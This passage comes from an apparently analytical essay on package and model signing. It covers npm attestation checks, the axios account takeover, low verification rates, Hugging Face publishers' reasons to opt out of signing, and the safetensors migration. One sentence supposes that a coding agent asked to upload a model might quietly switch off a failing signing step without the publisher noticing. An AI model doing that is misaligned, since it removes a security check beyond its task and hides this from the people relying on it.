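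Before making an exception, aube's users are supposed to compare the publisher, source code and release notes with those of the last trusted version, check the files for anything unexpected, and search for reports of a stolen account. This could easily take an hour for a package like `undici-types`. The recommended options are to choose an older version that still has the evidence, or to exempt only that release after a review. Exempting the whole package is for projects whose releases are always inconsistent.

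pnpm needed exceptions almost at once. Kochan, in *pnpm 10.22*, the next release in the series, added a way to list them, with a version of `chokidar`, a tool that watches files for changes, as an example. Kochan's *pnpm 10.27* then let users skip the check for releases older than an age they choose.

aube ships with 12 packages already exempt, under the heading "Wall of shame". `chokidar` and `undici-types` are among them, along with `vite`, `semver` and `react-redux`, which a great many JavaScript projects use. Each exemption spares thousands of developers a false alarm. It also means that someone who steals the account behind `semver` can publish without evidence, and aube's rule won't stop the release.

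Even a small lapse rate can create a need for such a list. If a project uses 100 packages with attestations, and each has a 99% chance of keeping its attestation in its newest release, the chance of updating all 100 without an alarm is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, again assuming independence.

The rule was off by default in pnpm version 10, but it is on by default in aube. People usually keep default settings elsewhere, so most users of that pnpm version probably never had the rule running.

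### The axios attack

On 31 March 2026 an attacker took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a library for making web requests, and published two malicious versions. According to the maintainer, whose explanation the security researcher Solar Designer (2026) copied to a public mailing list, the attacker had gained access to the maintainer's computer through a deception that involved impersonation, a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting.

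Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) compares npm's records for the last good version, 1.14.0, and the first malicious one, 1.14.1. The records list GitHub Actions as the publisher of 1.14.0, with a trusted-publisher entry, but list the maintainer's personal account as the publisher of 1.14.1, without that entry. The maintainer's email address had also changed.

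Those records settle the disagreement over whether axios used trusted publishing before the attack, at least for its main version. They cover the publisher entry but not the attestation. However, npm adds attestations to trusted-publishing releases by default, and VentureBeat reports that axios had them. A release published directly from a personal account skips the build service that would produce an attestation.

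Any program could have read the difference from 00:21 UTC, when the attacker published 1.14.1. By 01:38 another axios maintainer was working to mark the bad versions as unsafe. An employee of the security company StepSecurity reported the attack publicly at 02:19, and the attacker deleted the report. npm removed both versions at about 03:40. Datadog Security Labs don't say what first alerted anyone, so the missing entry may have served only to confirm the attack. npm's standard installer didn't compare the records. As Ledger points out, npm checks attestations only if the user runs a separate command after installing, and by then the malicious code in axios would already have run.

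pnpm's rule, had a user turned it on, should have blocked 1.14.1. By the logic of publication dates it should also have blocked the second malicious version, 0.30.4, though here the rule works almost by accident. The maintainer had set up trusted publishing for the 1.x versions but still published the older 0.x versions with a long-lived token. Any honest 0.x release that came out after the first trusted 1.x release would have set off the same alarm. A user who had grown tired of that and exempted axios altogether would have installed the attacker's version as well.

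A cruder measure, waiting a day before installing new versions, would have worked too. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* describes its current default of ignoring any version less than a day old, and the malicious versions lasted a little over three hours. Waiting needs no signatures and raises no false alarms, but it depends on somebody else finding the problem first.

### When nobody checks

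Most signatures get less attention than those of axios did. Of the 18 practitioners Kalu and colleagues interviewed, 14 said their teams signed their code changes, though for some this was optional. Only three said their teams verified those signatures. Two, both at one organisation, said they checked the signature on a build before deploying it. Three said they checked signatures on other people's packages, but only some of the time.

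One engineer believed everybody on the team signed, but said that if someone stopped, "I don't think much would really happen." Another participant's company signs hundreds of container images a day and has tried to interest its customers in the signatures. As far as this person knew, no customers checked them. The participants were experienced security people, and several helped run signing projects, so checking is unlikely to be more common among programmers in general.

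That company still signs despite its customers' indifference. It had put a lot of engineering work into an automated signing system, which keeps running. Four participants said organisations sign to satisfy a rule or a customer's requirements. Such obligations can also keep signing going when nobody looks at the signatures.

Python's attestations are a larger example. Pip, the standard program for installing Python packages, had no built-in check for them when they became the default in 2024 and still had none at the end of 2025, so users had to run a separate tool to verify one. Even so, attestations reached about a sixth of uploads in 2025. Nearly all the growth must have come from automation and PyPI's default, since most downloaders would not have noticed a missing attestation.

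Docker Content Trust, the signing system on Docker Hub, had a check built into the `docker` command, but users had to switch it on. Schorlemmer and colleagues found signatures on 1.0% of new tags in 2023, or around 50,000. When Docker announced in 2025 that it would retire the system, it said that less than 0.05% of Docker Hub downloads used it. The two figures measure different things two years apart, but they suggest that thousands of images kept receiving signatures that almost nobody checked.

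The retirement of Docker Content Trust was hardest on the few users who checked signatures. The certificates for Docker's official images began to expire in August 2025, which meant that downloads of those images would start to fail for users who had turned the check on. Docker advised them to turn it off. Publishers who had signed through Content Trust for years had to find another tool or stop signing.

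PyPI also dropped support for PGP signatures, which hardly anyone checked. So although a publisher's automated signing can continue when nobody checks the signatures, the service behind it may be shut down. Someone has to maintain the log, the certificates and the upload tool, and a system with almost no users is easy to cut. A model hub that signed by default could have millions of signatures and still face this problem if hardly anyone checked them.

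Whether checking makes publishers more likely to keep signing is less clear. It could plausibly do so through complaints, since a developer whose installation is blocked may contact the maintainer, who then repairs the release script. This is why aube tells its users to report inconsistent evidence. But maintainers may find it easier to ask to be added to the exception list, and nobody has compared lapse rates between packages whose users check and packages whose users don't.

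aube's list could provide a little evidence. aube says that it should remove a package's exemption once the project goes back to publishing consistently. If packages such as `vite` and `semver` left the list over the next year while similar packages outside it went on lapsing as before, that would suggest that complaints work. With only 12 packages, the answer would be a rough one.

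## How researchers upload models, and why they might opt out

Many lapses in signing software packages happen when a maintainer bypasses an automated release process. Many model publishers have no such process. They upload when a training run finishes or a paper is due, and some never upload again.

### From a notebook to the hub

Someone who trains a model in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results, can publish it by adding a line at the end, such as a call to `push_to_hub`. This creates a repository on Hugging Face if none exists and uploads the files, using an access token stored on the machine. On a university cluster, the same line may run overnight, at the end of a job that began two days earlier. People with small models can drag the files into a form on the website. People used to programming can copy the repository with git, add the weights and push the change.

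Keyless signing requires a login, which a researcher uploading through a browser can complete, but a cluster job has nobody to log in. A hub could instead accept the job's access token as proof of who is uploading and sign the files in that account's name. Researchers would then have nothing extra to do, but anyone who stole the token could sign files as well as upload them.

Once a software project's release script includes signing, each release is signed without anyone having to decide again. Researchers working in notebooks also reuse code, but they copy the upload line from their last project, a colleague or an example in the documentation, and a setting can get lost each time. If the library's upload function did the signing itself, the copied line would still produce a signed model.

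Opt-outs can also spread by copying. A researcher who turns signing off once to get past an error before a deadline may copy that setting into every later notebook. Coding agents could make opt-outs more common, because an agent told to upload a model might well turn off whichever step fails, and the publisher might never notice. Hugging Face now measures the traffic that agents send to its hub, but it is unclear how much of that traffic is uploads.

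### How often there is a next upload

Publishers can keep signing only if they upload again. Schorlemmer and colleagues excluded packages with fewer than five versions, so their counts before and after this filter give a rough idea of how often publishers upload new versions of the same package.

| Registry | Packages found | Packages with five or more versions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | 499,588 | 243,191 | 49% |
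| PyPI | 623,346 | 205,513 | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 559,517 | 128,338 | 23% |
| Docker Hub | 1,001,771 | 91,719 | 9% |

On Hugging Face, the filter also removed gated models, which people can download only after accepting terms or getting approval. These made up 0.9% of the total, too few to change the overall result.

The 23% is probably too high, because it counts commits, and a publisher can make several commits to release one model. A commit log that Palo Alto Networks reproduces shows that a publisher called DavidAU used the hub's Python library to upload quantized copies of a 40-billion-parameter model, each at a different precision and in its own commit. Five such copies would be enough to pass the filter.

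According to *When Models Meet Users* (2026), an earlier study by Castaño and colleagues found that maintenance on Hugging Face is mostly "perfective", meaning that publishers improve what is already there instead of repairing faults or adapting the model to new conditions. A hub that signed by default would have to sign these later commits too, but they provide little evidence about whether someone who signed one model would sign the next.

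For that, what matters is how many models each account publishes. If *A* accounts have published *M* models between them, then *A* of the uploads were somebody's first, and

share of uploads that could show persistence = 1 − *A* / *M*

With an average of two models per publishing account, half of all uploads could show whether publishers keep signing. With an average of ten, 90% could. Hugging Face doesn't seem to have published this average. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and just over two million public models, so even if every model came from a different account, more than four in five users would have published no public models.

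Publishers differ widely in ways the average doesn't show. In the earlier invented example, 900 publishers upload two models each and 100 upload 50 each. Of the hub's 6,800 uploads, 5,800 are repeats, and 4,900 of those come from the 100 busy accounts. A persistence rate for the whole hub would therefore mostly reflect those accounts, although 90% of publishers had only one chance to continue signing.

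Some of the busiest real publishers are companies and institutes. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba has released more than 460 models in its Qwen family. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, says it publishes more new models, datasets and other items a year than any other organisation in Hugging Face's official ranking. These organisations release often enough that a script to sign their files would be worth writing.

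But they account for few of the new repositories. NVIDIA and AMD each published more than 200 models in the first seven months of 2026, the most of any company, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's August report. The hub grew from 2.43 million public models to 2.96 million over the same months, so the two companies together supplied roughly one new model in a thousand.

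An academic who has uploaded one or two models has little reason to return to them. According to research by Choksi and colleagues, cited by Hugging Face, interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average. If a README correction breaks the signature a year later, the author may have changed jobs, and few people will be looking at the model. For publishers like this, default signing has to work on the first upload and keep working after small edits without anyone's help.

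### Where the downloads go

A hub might not need every publisher to sign, because downloads are concentrated in a small share of models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) listed the 200 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face for each week from June 2020 to August 2025. The 265 weekly lists contained only 2,875 different models, about 0.15% of those on the hub, and these received 49.6% of all downloads.

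Hugging Face's spring report attributes the same 49.6% to the top 200 models overall. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* repeats the claim with the figure rounded. The claim looks like a misreading of 200 models a week as 200 in total.

Downloads are even more concentrated in the August figures, where 1.5% of repositories, or about 44,000, received 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% of repositories had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. These figures imply that only about 426,000 had at least 200 downloads, whereas Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 such models a year earlier. Lifetime totals don't fall, so unless publishers deleted hundreds of thousands of models, the two analyses must have counted differently. Both still imply that a minority of models receives nearly all the downloads.

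Use in public applications is similarly concentrated. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) found that 57,414 of about 2.56 million models, or 2.24%, were linked to at least one Space, a small application that runs on Hugging Face. The most-used tenth of those models had 79.8% of the links.

A hub could therefore ask the publishers of a few tens of thousands of repositories to sign, and cover almost all downloads without changing any default. But nobody knows on release day which models will become popular. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, trained classifiers to tell popular models from unpopular ones using 31 features, such as the length of the documentation and the number of files. When popularity was measured by downloads, the best classifier ranked a popular model above an unpopular one about 86% of the time. That is good, but the models had been on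 the hub for at least six months, and their publishers may have improved the documentation because people were using them. Predictions made at upload would probably be less accurate. Signing every model by default would cover the future popular ones before anyone has a reason to tamper with them.

Defaults help much less with old models. None of the 25 most-downloaded models of 2026 came out that year, and 13 are dated 2022. Some of those 13 may be older, because Hugging Face began recording creation dates in March 2022 and gave that month's date to every model already on the site (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*). Contacting the publishers directly makes more sense for models like these.

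Download counts also include a lot of automatic traffic. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose tests fetch OPT-125M, a small 2022 model that hardly anyone uses otherwise. *The ATOM Report* (2026) warns that test systems, bots and repeated downloads inflate the totals, particularly for small models. Both papers rightly treat this traffic as noise in measuring which models people use. It matters more for security, because a test server that fetches a tampered file can run it with nobody watching.

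### Fine-tunes, merges and compressed copies

Much of what people download is a model that someone other than the original publisher has modified. A fine-tune is a model trained further on new data, and a merge combines the weights of two or more models. Fine-tunes and merges, like quantized copies, have different bytes from the original, so the original publisher's signature no longer matches and whoever made the new version has to sign it.

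Adapters are a partial exception. An adapter is a small file of adjustments that a program applies to the original weights when it loads them. The original files don't change, so a user who downloads them separately can still check their signature, but the adapter needs its own signature.

Laufer and colleagues traced these relations across 1.86 million models. One of their examples is IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 descendants, many made by outside developers. Of its 18 direct offspring, five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantized copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had offspring, but from those two the family grew to five generations. If IBM had signed the original, its signature would have covered only one of the family's 147 models.

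Qwen is a much larger case, with 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face in August 2026, according to the report as quoted by Constellation Research. By the end of November there were more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). Alibaba itself reported over 300,000 in August, presumably using a broader definition. Even with the lowest figure, there are about 330 derivatives for each model that Alibaba could sign.

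Original publishers make very few of the model files meant for local use. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that Qwen made 54 of the 28,531 conversions of its models to GGUF, the format for running models on ordinary computers. The number of repositories that declare GGUF support rose by 464% in seven months, while the hub as a whole grew by about 22%.

Many people download these conversions, so a signing campaign aimed at the famous laboratories would have missed the most downloaded publisher of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. That publisher was lmstudio-community, an account that repackages models for a desktop program. It received 16.4% of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' count, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account and 4.6% for Qwen's.

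Makers of conversions are among the publishers most likely to opt out of default signing, because they upload so often. But someone who publishes eight sizes of every new model almost certainly uses a script, and could add signing to it. A hub that introduces default signing would do well to test it with a few of these publishers first, since a single bad experience could leave thousands of models unsigned.

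Long families pose another problem for anyone who wants to trace a model back to its origin. Suppose each publisher in a chain signs with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. A fifth-generation model then has a complete chain of signatures with a probability of

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

Even a complete chain of signatures shows only who released each model. To link a model to its parent, the publisher would have to sign a statement that includes the parent's hash and describes how they changed it. A merged model would need a hash for every parent. At present, the family trees depend on labels that publishers write themselves.

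### Reasons to opt out

No hub has published figures on publishers who turned signing off, so nobody knows why they would. There is some evidence of circumstances that could give publishers several reasons to opt out, but whether anyone would do so because of them is mostly conjecture.

Anonymous peer review conflicts most clearly with signing. Many machine-learning venues hide authors' names from reviewers, and an author who wants reviewers to try a model has to upload it somewhere. A signature that contains a university email address would identify the author. Anonymity in review is often partial, however. The public version of *Economies of Open Intelligence*, by Longpre and colleagues, names nine authors, while the copy under review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* lists only "Anonymous authors", so a reviewer who searched for the title would find the names.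 Nobody seems to have counted how many models go online for anonymous review. The need for anonymity is also temporary, since an author may want no name on a model for four months and full credit afterwards.

Other publishers may want to stay pseudonymous permanently. Developers without an affiliation account for 38.7% of all-time downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data, the largest share of any group. Many of these developers may use their real names, but some probably don't want an employer to connect them with a hobby, especially if they publish models whose safety training they have removed. Those publishers would have a strong reason to opt out of a signature that contains a personal email address.

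A permanent entry in Sigstore's public log could put off even people who don't mind being identified today. Privacy was one of the complaints about the log in interviews by Kalu and colleagues, though the interviewees were security practitioners in industry. The log may bother academics less because they already print their email addresses on their papers, but a student who uploads a first model from a private account could feel differently about the entry ten years later.

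A more practical difficulty is that a laboratory may publish everything through one account that several members use, while each member logs in to the signing service with a personal address. Downloaders would then see one name on the spring release and another on the autumn release, and a program that expected the first name would report a problem. When a student graduates, the laboratory would have to tell users about the change, and it might decide that not signing is easier. This is conjecture, but companies face the same problem and usually solve it by signing from a build service instead of under a person's name.

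Some researchers might object to signing on principle, because the open-model community values building things without asking anyone and dislikes restrictions. The introduction to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) praises speech models for te reo Māori, a crop-disease model for East African farmers and a Swiss national model, and adds that "None of them asked permission". Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive from parent model to derivative, sometimes departing from the parent's terms.

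Signing by default, however, does not restrict publishers as long as they can turn it off and unsigned models remain just as easy to find. The objection would be stronger if companies began to refuse unsigned models or the hub ranked them lower, because a publisher could then reasonably feel that they no longer had a real choice. A publisher who expected this might opt out early in protest, but there is no evidence yet that anyone would.

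Lack of reward is the best-supported motive for opting out, though it explains less than it seems to. Hugging Face lets visitors sort models by downloads or likes, and signing doesn't directly increase either. Most publishers get little attention of any kind. Wu and colleagues found that 93% of 967,002 models at least six months old and at least 300 MiB in size had fewer than two likes. The popular models had longer documentation and more code examples, but signatures weren't among the 31 features studied, so the study can't show whether signed models do better.

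Publishers often skip voluntary work that mainly helps other people. *When Models Meet Users* cites a count of 159,000 models, of which 32% specified a licence and 14% disclosed their training data. The low rate of opt-in signing fits this pattern. Lack of reward does not give publishers a reason to opt out, because a publisher who gains nothing from a signature also gains nothing from removing it. It becomes a problem when signing starts to cause trouble, for example when an upload fails and the publisher has no reason to find out why.

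### What signing offers researchers

Several of the values that might make researchers suspicious of signing are also reasons to support it. The Open Source Initiative describes openness as the ability to use, study, share and modify a system, and a signature prevents none of these. Anyone can still change a signed model and release the result, with or without their own signature.

Credit is the benefit most likely to interest an academic. A signature with an entry in a public log records that a particular account released these exact weights by a certain time. If another group later uploads the same files under its own name, the original authors can point to the earlier entry. This works best when they sign at upload, because if they don't sign and a copier does, the only record will support the copier's claim. The protection covers only exact copies. If a rival trains the model for a few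 more minutes, the hash changes, and the log can't show where the new weights came from.

Exact copies are common enough to matter. The most-downloaded models in Longpre and colleagues' lists include `yolo-world-mirror` and `stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive`, which, judging by their names, seem to preserve someone else's work. If the original publisher had signed the files, the copier could upload the signature with them, and users could check that the copy was faithful without trusting the copier, even if the original page were gone. This may be the best argument for signing for people who want research to stay available after a company loses interest in it.

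Reproducibility is a weaker reason to sign. Someone repeating an experiment needs to know they have the same weights as the authors, and a hash printed in the paper is enough for that. A signature helps when the paper gives only the model's name, or when there are many versions to tell apart. Ai2 publishes intermediate checkpoints, training data and evaluations along with its finished models so that others can reproduce its work. If the checkpoints were signed, a researcher who got one from a colleague could confirm which release it came from.

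Signatures can also expose impostors, but only to users who know which identity to expect. Users have no such expectation for an unknown doctoral student, so this mainly benefits publishers who already have a reputation.

### Signing under a pseudonym

Most of the privacy objections concern the name in the signature, and a hub can choose that name. If it used the publisher's account name instead of an email address, the signature would reveal nothing that the model's page doesn't already show. Downloaders could still check that today's model comes from the same account as last year's, which is often all they want to know. For example, someone who has used a pseudonymous publisher's conversions for two years doesn't need to know the publisher's real name.

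The same method covers most of what anonymous review requires. Researchers open a new account, upload the model and let the hub sign it under a meaningless name. After the review decision, they sign the same files again from their usual account to claim credit. The order matters because if the laboratory has already signed an identical folder under its own name, both log entries contain the same hash, and a reviewer who searches for it will find the laboratory. Changing one file in the anonymous folder, such as removing the authors' names from the README, gives the signed list a different hash and prevents this. The weights still have the same hash, so a reviewer could match them if the laboratory had published its own copy.

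Some designs hide the signer's identity cryptographically. In 2023 Merrill, Newman and colleagues proposed one called Speranza for software registries. It aims to let a user confirm that an authorised person signed a package without learning who that person is. It relies on commitments, which fix a value without revealing it. Two commitments to the same value look unrelated.

1. The registry keeps a private list of who may publish each package. In public it shows only a commitment to each person's identity, *C*₁.
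2. When one of these people wants to sign, they log in, and the certificate authority issues a certificate that contains a fresh commitment to the same identity, *C*₂.
3. The signer adds a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces others of a fact without revealing anything else. Here the fact is that *C*₁ and *C*₂ contain the same identity.
4. The user checks the signature and the proof, and learns only that the signer was on the list.

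In a standard construction the identity is a number *m*, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are random numbers that hide it:

*C*₁ = *g*ᵐ × *h*^*r*₁ and *C*₂ = *g*ᵐ × *h*^*r*₂

Here *g* and *h* are public values in a group where nobody can find what power of *g* gives *h*. Dividing one commitment by the other cancels the identity and leaves *h* to the power *r*₁ − *r*₂. The signer proves they know this exponent. If the identities differed, a power of *g* would remain and the signer couldn't produce the proof. In the prototype, signing and checking each took under a millisecond, even for a registry with millions of packages.

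Speranza is more complicated than one person with one pseudonymous account needs. It would be more useful to a laboratory with a shared account. The hub could keep a private list of the laboratory's ten members, and any of them could sign from their own login. Downloaders would see that someone from the laboratory had signed, but not which member. When a member graduated, the hub could update the list without causing anyone's signature checks to fail.

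The registry and the certificate authority would still know who each publisher is, so Speranza would not protect publishers from a court order or a break-in at either one. Speranza also makes stolen logins harder to detect, because people can't search a log of commitments for their own addresses. The certificate authority would therefore have to notify people each time it issued a certificate in their name.

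## Defaults that model publishers already live with

Model publishers already live with a different kind of security default. Since late 2023, transformers, Hugging Face's library for training, saving and uploading models, has saved weights in a safer file format unless the publisher asks for the old one.

### From pickle to safetensors

Most people who build models with PyTorch, the leading library, used to save them with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing an object in a file. A pickle file works like a small program. When someone opens it, Python follows its instructions to rebuild the object, and those instructions can import and call almost any function on the computer. A normal file calls functions that rebuild arrays of numbers, but a malicious one can call `os.system`, which runs any command the attacker chooses. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers'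 Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that deletes the user's files as soon as the model loads. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that real malicious models on Hugging Face have stolen passwords and opened remote connections to victims' machines.

Hugging Face released an alternative, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists the name and data type of each array of weights, and the weights follow. The file has no instructions for a program to run. The drawback is that publishers can't store anything else in it, such as the model's architecture.

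Hugging Face moved publishers to the safetensors format in stages. It first had the format audited, then planned to make it a core part of the transformers library. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the default would change only once enough users had software that could open the new files.

| When | Change | Rule for publishers who save with transformers |
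|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Hugging Face releases safetensors | Opt-in |
| Version 4.30.0 | The library loads the safetensors file first if a repository has both formats | Opt-in |
| Version 4.35.0, late 2023 | The library saves safetensors unless the publisher asks for the old format | Opt-out |
| Version 5.0.0, January 2026 | The library drops the setting for the old format | Mandate |

To opt out under version 4.35.0, publishers had to add `safe_serialization=False` to every command that saved a model, according to *pypi transformers 4.35.0*, Hugging Face's release notes for the switch. No account setting turned the default off permanently, so a publisher who opted out once would save in safetensors again the next time unless their script kept the argument.

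The opt-out lasted a little over two years. Hugging Face's *Models* documentation for version 5.10.1 no longer lists the setting. According to *The Breaking Change* (alm0stsurely, 2026), LlamaFactory, a popular tool for fine-tuning models, passed the setting at every export, whichever format the user wanted. So after the upgrade, its exports to the hub failed even for people who had never opted out.

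alm0stsurely reckons that the chance of any given user still asking for the old format was "effectively zero" by then, but offers no count. LlamaFactory had its own switch for exporting in the old format, which suggests that somebody had wanted it. Since January 2026 the question has been harder to answer, because library users no longer have the choice. The rule doesn't bind everyone, though. A publisher can still save a pickle file with PyTorch directly and upload that.

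### Old models, and publishers who never answered

A new default doesn't change files already on a hub. For those, Hugging Face built a tool that converts a pickle model to safetensors and opens a pull request, a proposed change that the publisher can accept with a click. Anyone can run the tool on any public model, so the request often comes from a stranger.

Casey and colleagues collected 43,596 of these requests. Publishers had merged 13.9%, 83.5% were still open, and the remaining 2.6% or so had been closed without merging. About 84% of the requests that got a decision were therefore accepted.

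Under this opt-in rule, a model stayed in the old format if its publisher didn't respond. If silence had counted as consent, up to 97% of the conversions would have gone through instead of 14%, which gives a rough idea of how much the default matters. The true gap would probably have been smaller, because some of the publishers who ignored a request would have objected to a change they hadn't approved. Others may never have seen the request.

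If a hub asked publishers to sign their old models and they responded as they did to the conversion tool, about one in seven would act. The share might be lower for signing, since accepting a finished file takes less effort than logging in to sign one. However, the merge rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Requests from Hugging Face's own staff had a merge rate of 93%, which reflects the staff's access and connections more than how publishers respond in general.

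Some publishers had good reasons to hesitate. Casey and colleagues found 27 requests with at least two comments from people, and the main worry was whether the converted model still worked. Some converted files crashed or wouldn't load, and one user kept getting the original model's output instead of the fine-tuned model's. In February 2024, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed how to hijack the conversion service, which had to open each untrusted pickle file to convert it. A signing service would avoid that danger because it only needs to hash the files. But it would still be an attractive target because it could sign in publishers' names.

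Casey and colleagues also examined 1,032 repositories that were created before safetensors existed and last changed in 2024. In these, 418 commits added a safetensors file, and 95.7% of those commits merged a request from the conversion tool. The other 18 or so came from publishers who had made the file some other way. Casey and colleagues conclude that developers are "willing and ready" to adopt secure formats, but their numbers may show only that publishers accept a secure format if someone else does the work.

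Their figures imply that about 399 of the 1,032 repositories, or 39%, had converted. That overstates how many old models converted, because merging a request counts as changing the repository. A model that nobody had touched for years could therefore enter the sample by converting in 2024. There were 131 conversions on 27 March 2024 alone.

Of the repositories that converted, 98.7% also kept the pickle file. An attacker who gets into the account can still tamper with the pickle file, and a user with older software may still load it. A publisher may also update one file and forget the other, which leaves two different models under one name. Signing an old model doesn't create a second copy of the model, because the signature covers the existing files.

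### New uploads

To measure the default's effect, someone would have to compare the formats of models that publishers saved with transformers shortly before and shortly after version 4.35.0. Neither Casey and colleagues nor Kellas and colleagues did this. In Casey and colleagues' study, most of the 18 or so commits that didn't come from the conversion tool date from after November 2023, about when the default changed. This hints at an effect, but the number of commits is tiny, and a sample of repositories last changed in 2024 will contain many late commits anyway.

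Kellas and colleagues checked the file formats in repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025. In March 2025, more than a year after the switch, 44.9% of 16,661 repositories still contained a pickle file. About 21% had only pickle files, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. (Elsewhere the paper gives 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which would be 27%.) Pickle-only repositories were downloaded over 400 million times a month, and those with both formats 1.7 billion times.

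That looks bad for the default, but popular repositories are often old, and the study doesn't separate them by age. Let *a* be the share of these repositories that predate the switch, and *o* the share of those that contain pickle. Then

share of newer repositories with pickle = (44.9% − *a* × *o*) / (1 − *a*)

Suppose *o* is 80%. If half of the repositories are older than the switch, about 10% of the newer ones contain pickle. If only a third are older, about 27% of the newer ones do. The published figure could therefore mean that nearly all publishers kept the default, or that about a quarter avoided or refused it.

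Many of the publishers who didn't follow the safetensors default probably never encountered it, because it applied to people who saved models through transformers. Publishers who work with other libraries, such as flair for text or ultralytics for images, save through those libraries' own functions. PyPI's attestations are limited in the same way. Most uploads that qualify have one, but most uploads don't qualify. A signing default inside one upload library would miss everyone who uses git or the website. It would also reach people only as they upgraded, as happened with safetensors, whereas a hub that signed on its own servers could cover every upload from the first day.

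Safetensors was widely used by April 2026, when the PyTorch Foundation (2026) took over the project and the foundation's chief technology officer called the format a de facto standard for distributing open models. The announcement is promotional and contains no adoption figures. In it, two people from Hugging Face describe the move as a step towards using a safe format "everywhere by default", so they evidently didn't think all publishers were doing so yet.

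### Who turned the safer setting off

Nobody seems to have counted how many publishers used `safe_serialization=False` to turn off safetensors. The few recorded cases involve models that failed to save in that format. In the forum thread *Using Trainer to save a Bartforsequenceclassification model*, a user had trouble saving a model in which two parts share the same weights, which safetensors doesn't handle the way PyTorch does. The only workaround the user could find was to turn safetensors off. Casey and colleagues found a pull request that also turned it off because the model couldn't be saved as safetensors.

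One person can opt out of a loading default on behalf of thousands of others. PyTorch's restricted loader, which opens pickle files but allows only a short list of functions, became the default in version 2.6. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the notice announcing the switch, PyTorch told users to turn it off with `weights_only=False` for files that store a whole model object instead of just its weights. Kellas and colleagues tested 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model the restricted loader would reject.

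flair's models are among those that fail, so flair's maintainers turned the restriction off inside their own library. Anyone who loads a model with flair has therefore opted out of PyTorch's protection, probably without knowing it. One flair model alone has had more than a million downloads. Kellas and colleagues put such decisions down to convenience and pressure from users.

The same could happen with signing. Tools like LlamaFactory upload models on behalf of their users, and if signing caused errors, a tool's maintainer could switch it off for every user with one line of code. A hub would then see thousands of opt-outs that no publisher had chosen. It would do better to look for the tool that caused them than to survey the publishers.

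### Speed, identity and repeated work

Even if almost every transformers user kept safetensors, fewer publishers might keep a signing default, because signing doesn't make anything faster. Safetensors gave publishers and their users a benefit they could notice. Hugging Face's *Safetensors* advertises the format as safe and "really fast", and in one discussion that Casey and colleagues quote, a developer says the loading time matters more than the precaution. The format was also already gaining ground in 2023, when most of that year's uploads came before the default changed, so the default doesn't explain all of its adoption.

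Model-loading libraries also gave priority to safetensors before publishers had to do anything. From version 4.30.0, Hugging Face's Transformers library loaded the safetensors files when a model had both safetensors and pickle files. No widely used loader gives signed models priority over unsigned ones, so publishers who sign today get no similar help.

The other big difference from signing is that a safetensors file reveals nothing about who made it, so nobody had to opt out to stay anonymous. The work is also done only once. A publisher can correct the README for years without affecting the weights file, but any such edit breaks a signature that covers the whole folder.

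Signing is easier to accept in one respect, though, because it leaves the model unchanged. Safetensors changes the file that holds the model, and publishers worried, sometimes rightly, that the model would behave differently afterwards. If a hub signed files in the background and a failed signature never blocked an upload, most of the technical complaints that led people to turn safetensors off would not arise. The objections about names and privacy would remain, and there is no evidence from safetensors about how common those are.

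### Model cards that write themselves

Hugging Face's libraries also set a default for documentation. A model card is the page that describes a model, stored in the repository's README file. The training tool in transformers can write one automatically. It fills in the information it has, such as the training settings and test scores, and puts a placeholder under headings like intended uses, where only the publisher knows the answer.

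Publishers often leave the placeholders unfilled. In the count of 159,000 models mentioned earlier, only a minority specified a licence or disclosed their training data, even though a template was available. That count combines handwritten cards, generated cards and models with no card, so it can't show how much the template helped.

A signature is one of the parts that the software can complete by default without any input from the publisher, because the hub already has the hashes, the account and the time. But if a hub generated a signed statement about training data by default, the statement would probably be blank, even though its signature was valid.

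Model cards also show how a background step can get in a publisher's way. When transformers uploads a model, it reads the existing card and writes it back. Earlier versions had an option to ignore errors in the card's metadata, the labelled facts at the top. According to *pypi transformers 5.0.0*, Hugging Face's release notes for that version, the option was removed because the upload would fail later anyway. A formatting mistake in the documentation can stop someone from publishing a model. If signing caused failures like this, publishers would turn it off.

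### Companies that sign as a rule

A few organisations sign their models as a matter of policy. Their record is weak evidence of whether individuals would keep a default, because the employee who uploads the model doesn't choose whether to sign it. It can show whether a signing process keeps running once it is built, but so far the public evidence is mostly announcements.

NVIDIA signs its own models just before adding them to its NGC catalogue, so a release that follows the normal route is signed automatically. The catalogue shows a "Signed" badge on a model's main page and in its version history. NVIDIA's account of the policy doesn't include counts of signed and unsigned versions or establish whether every 2026 release is signed. Its command-line tool has a "Has Signed Version" column, but judging by its name, the column would still read "True" if NVIDIA had signed an early version and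 forgotten to sign the latest. The version histories are a better place to check for lapses.

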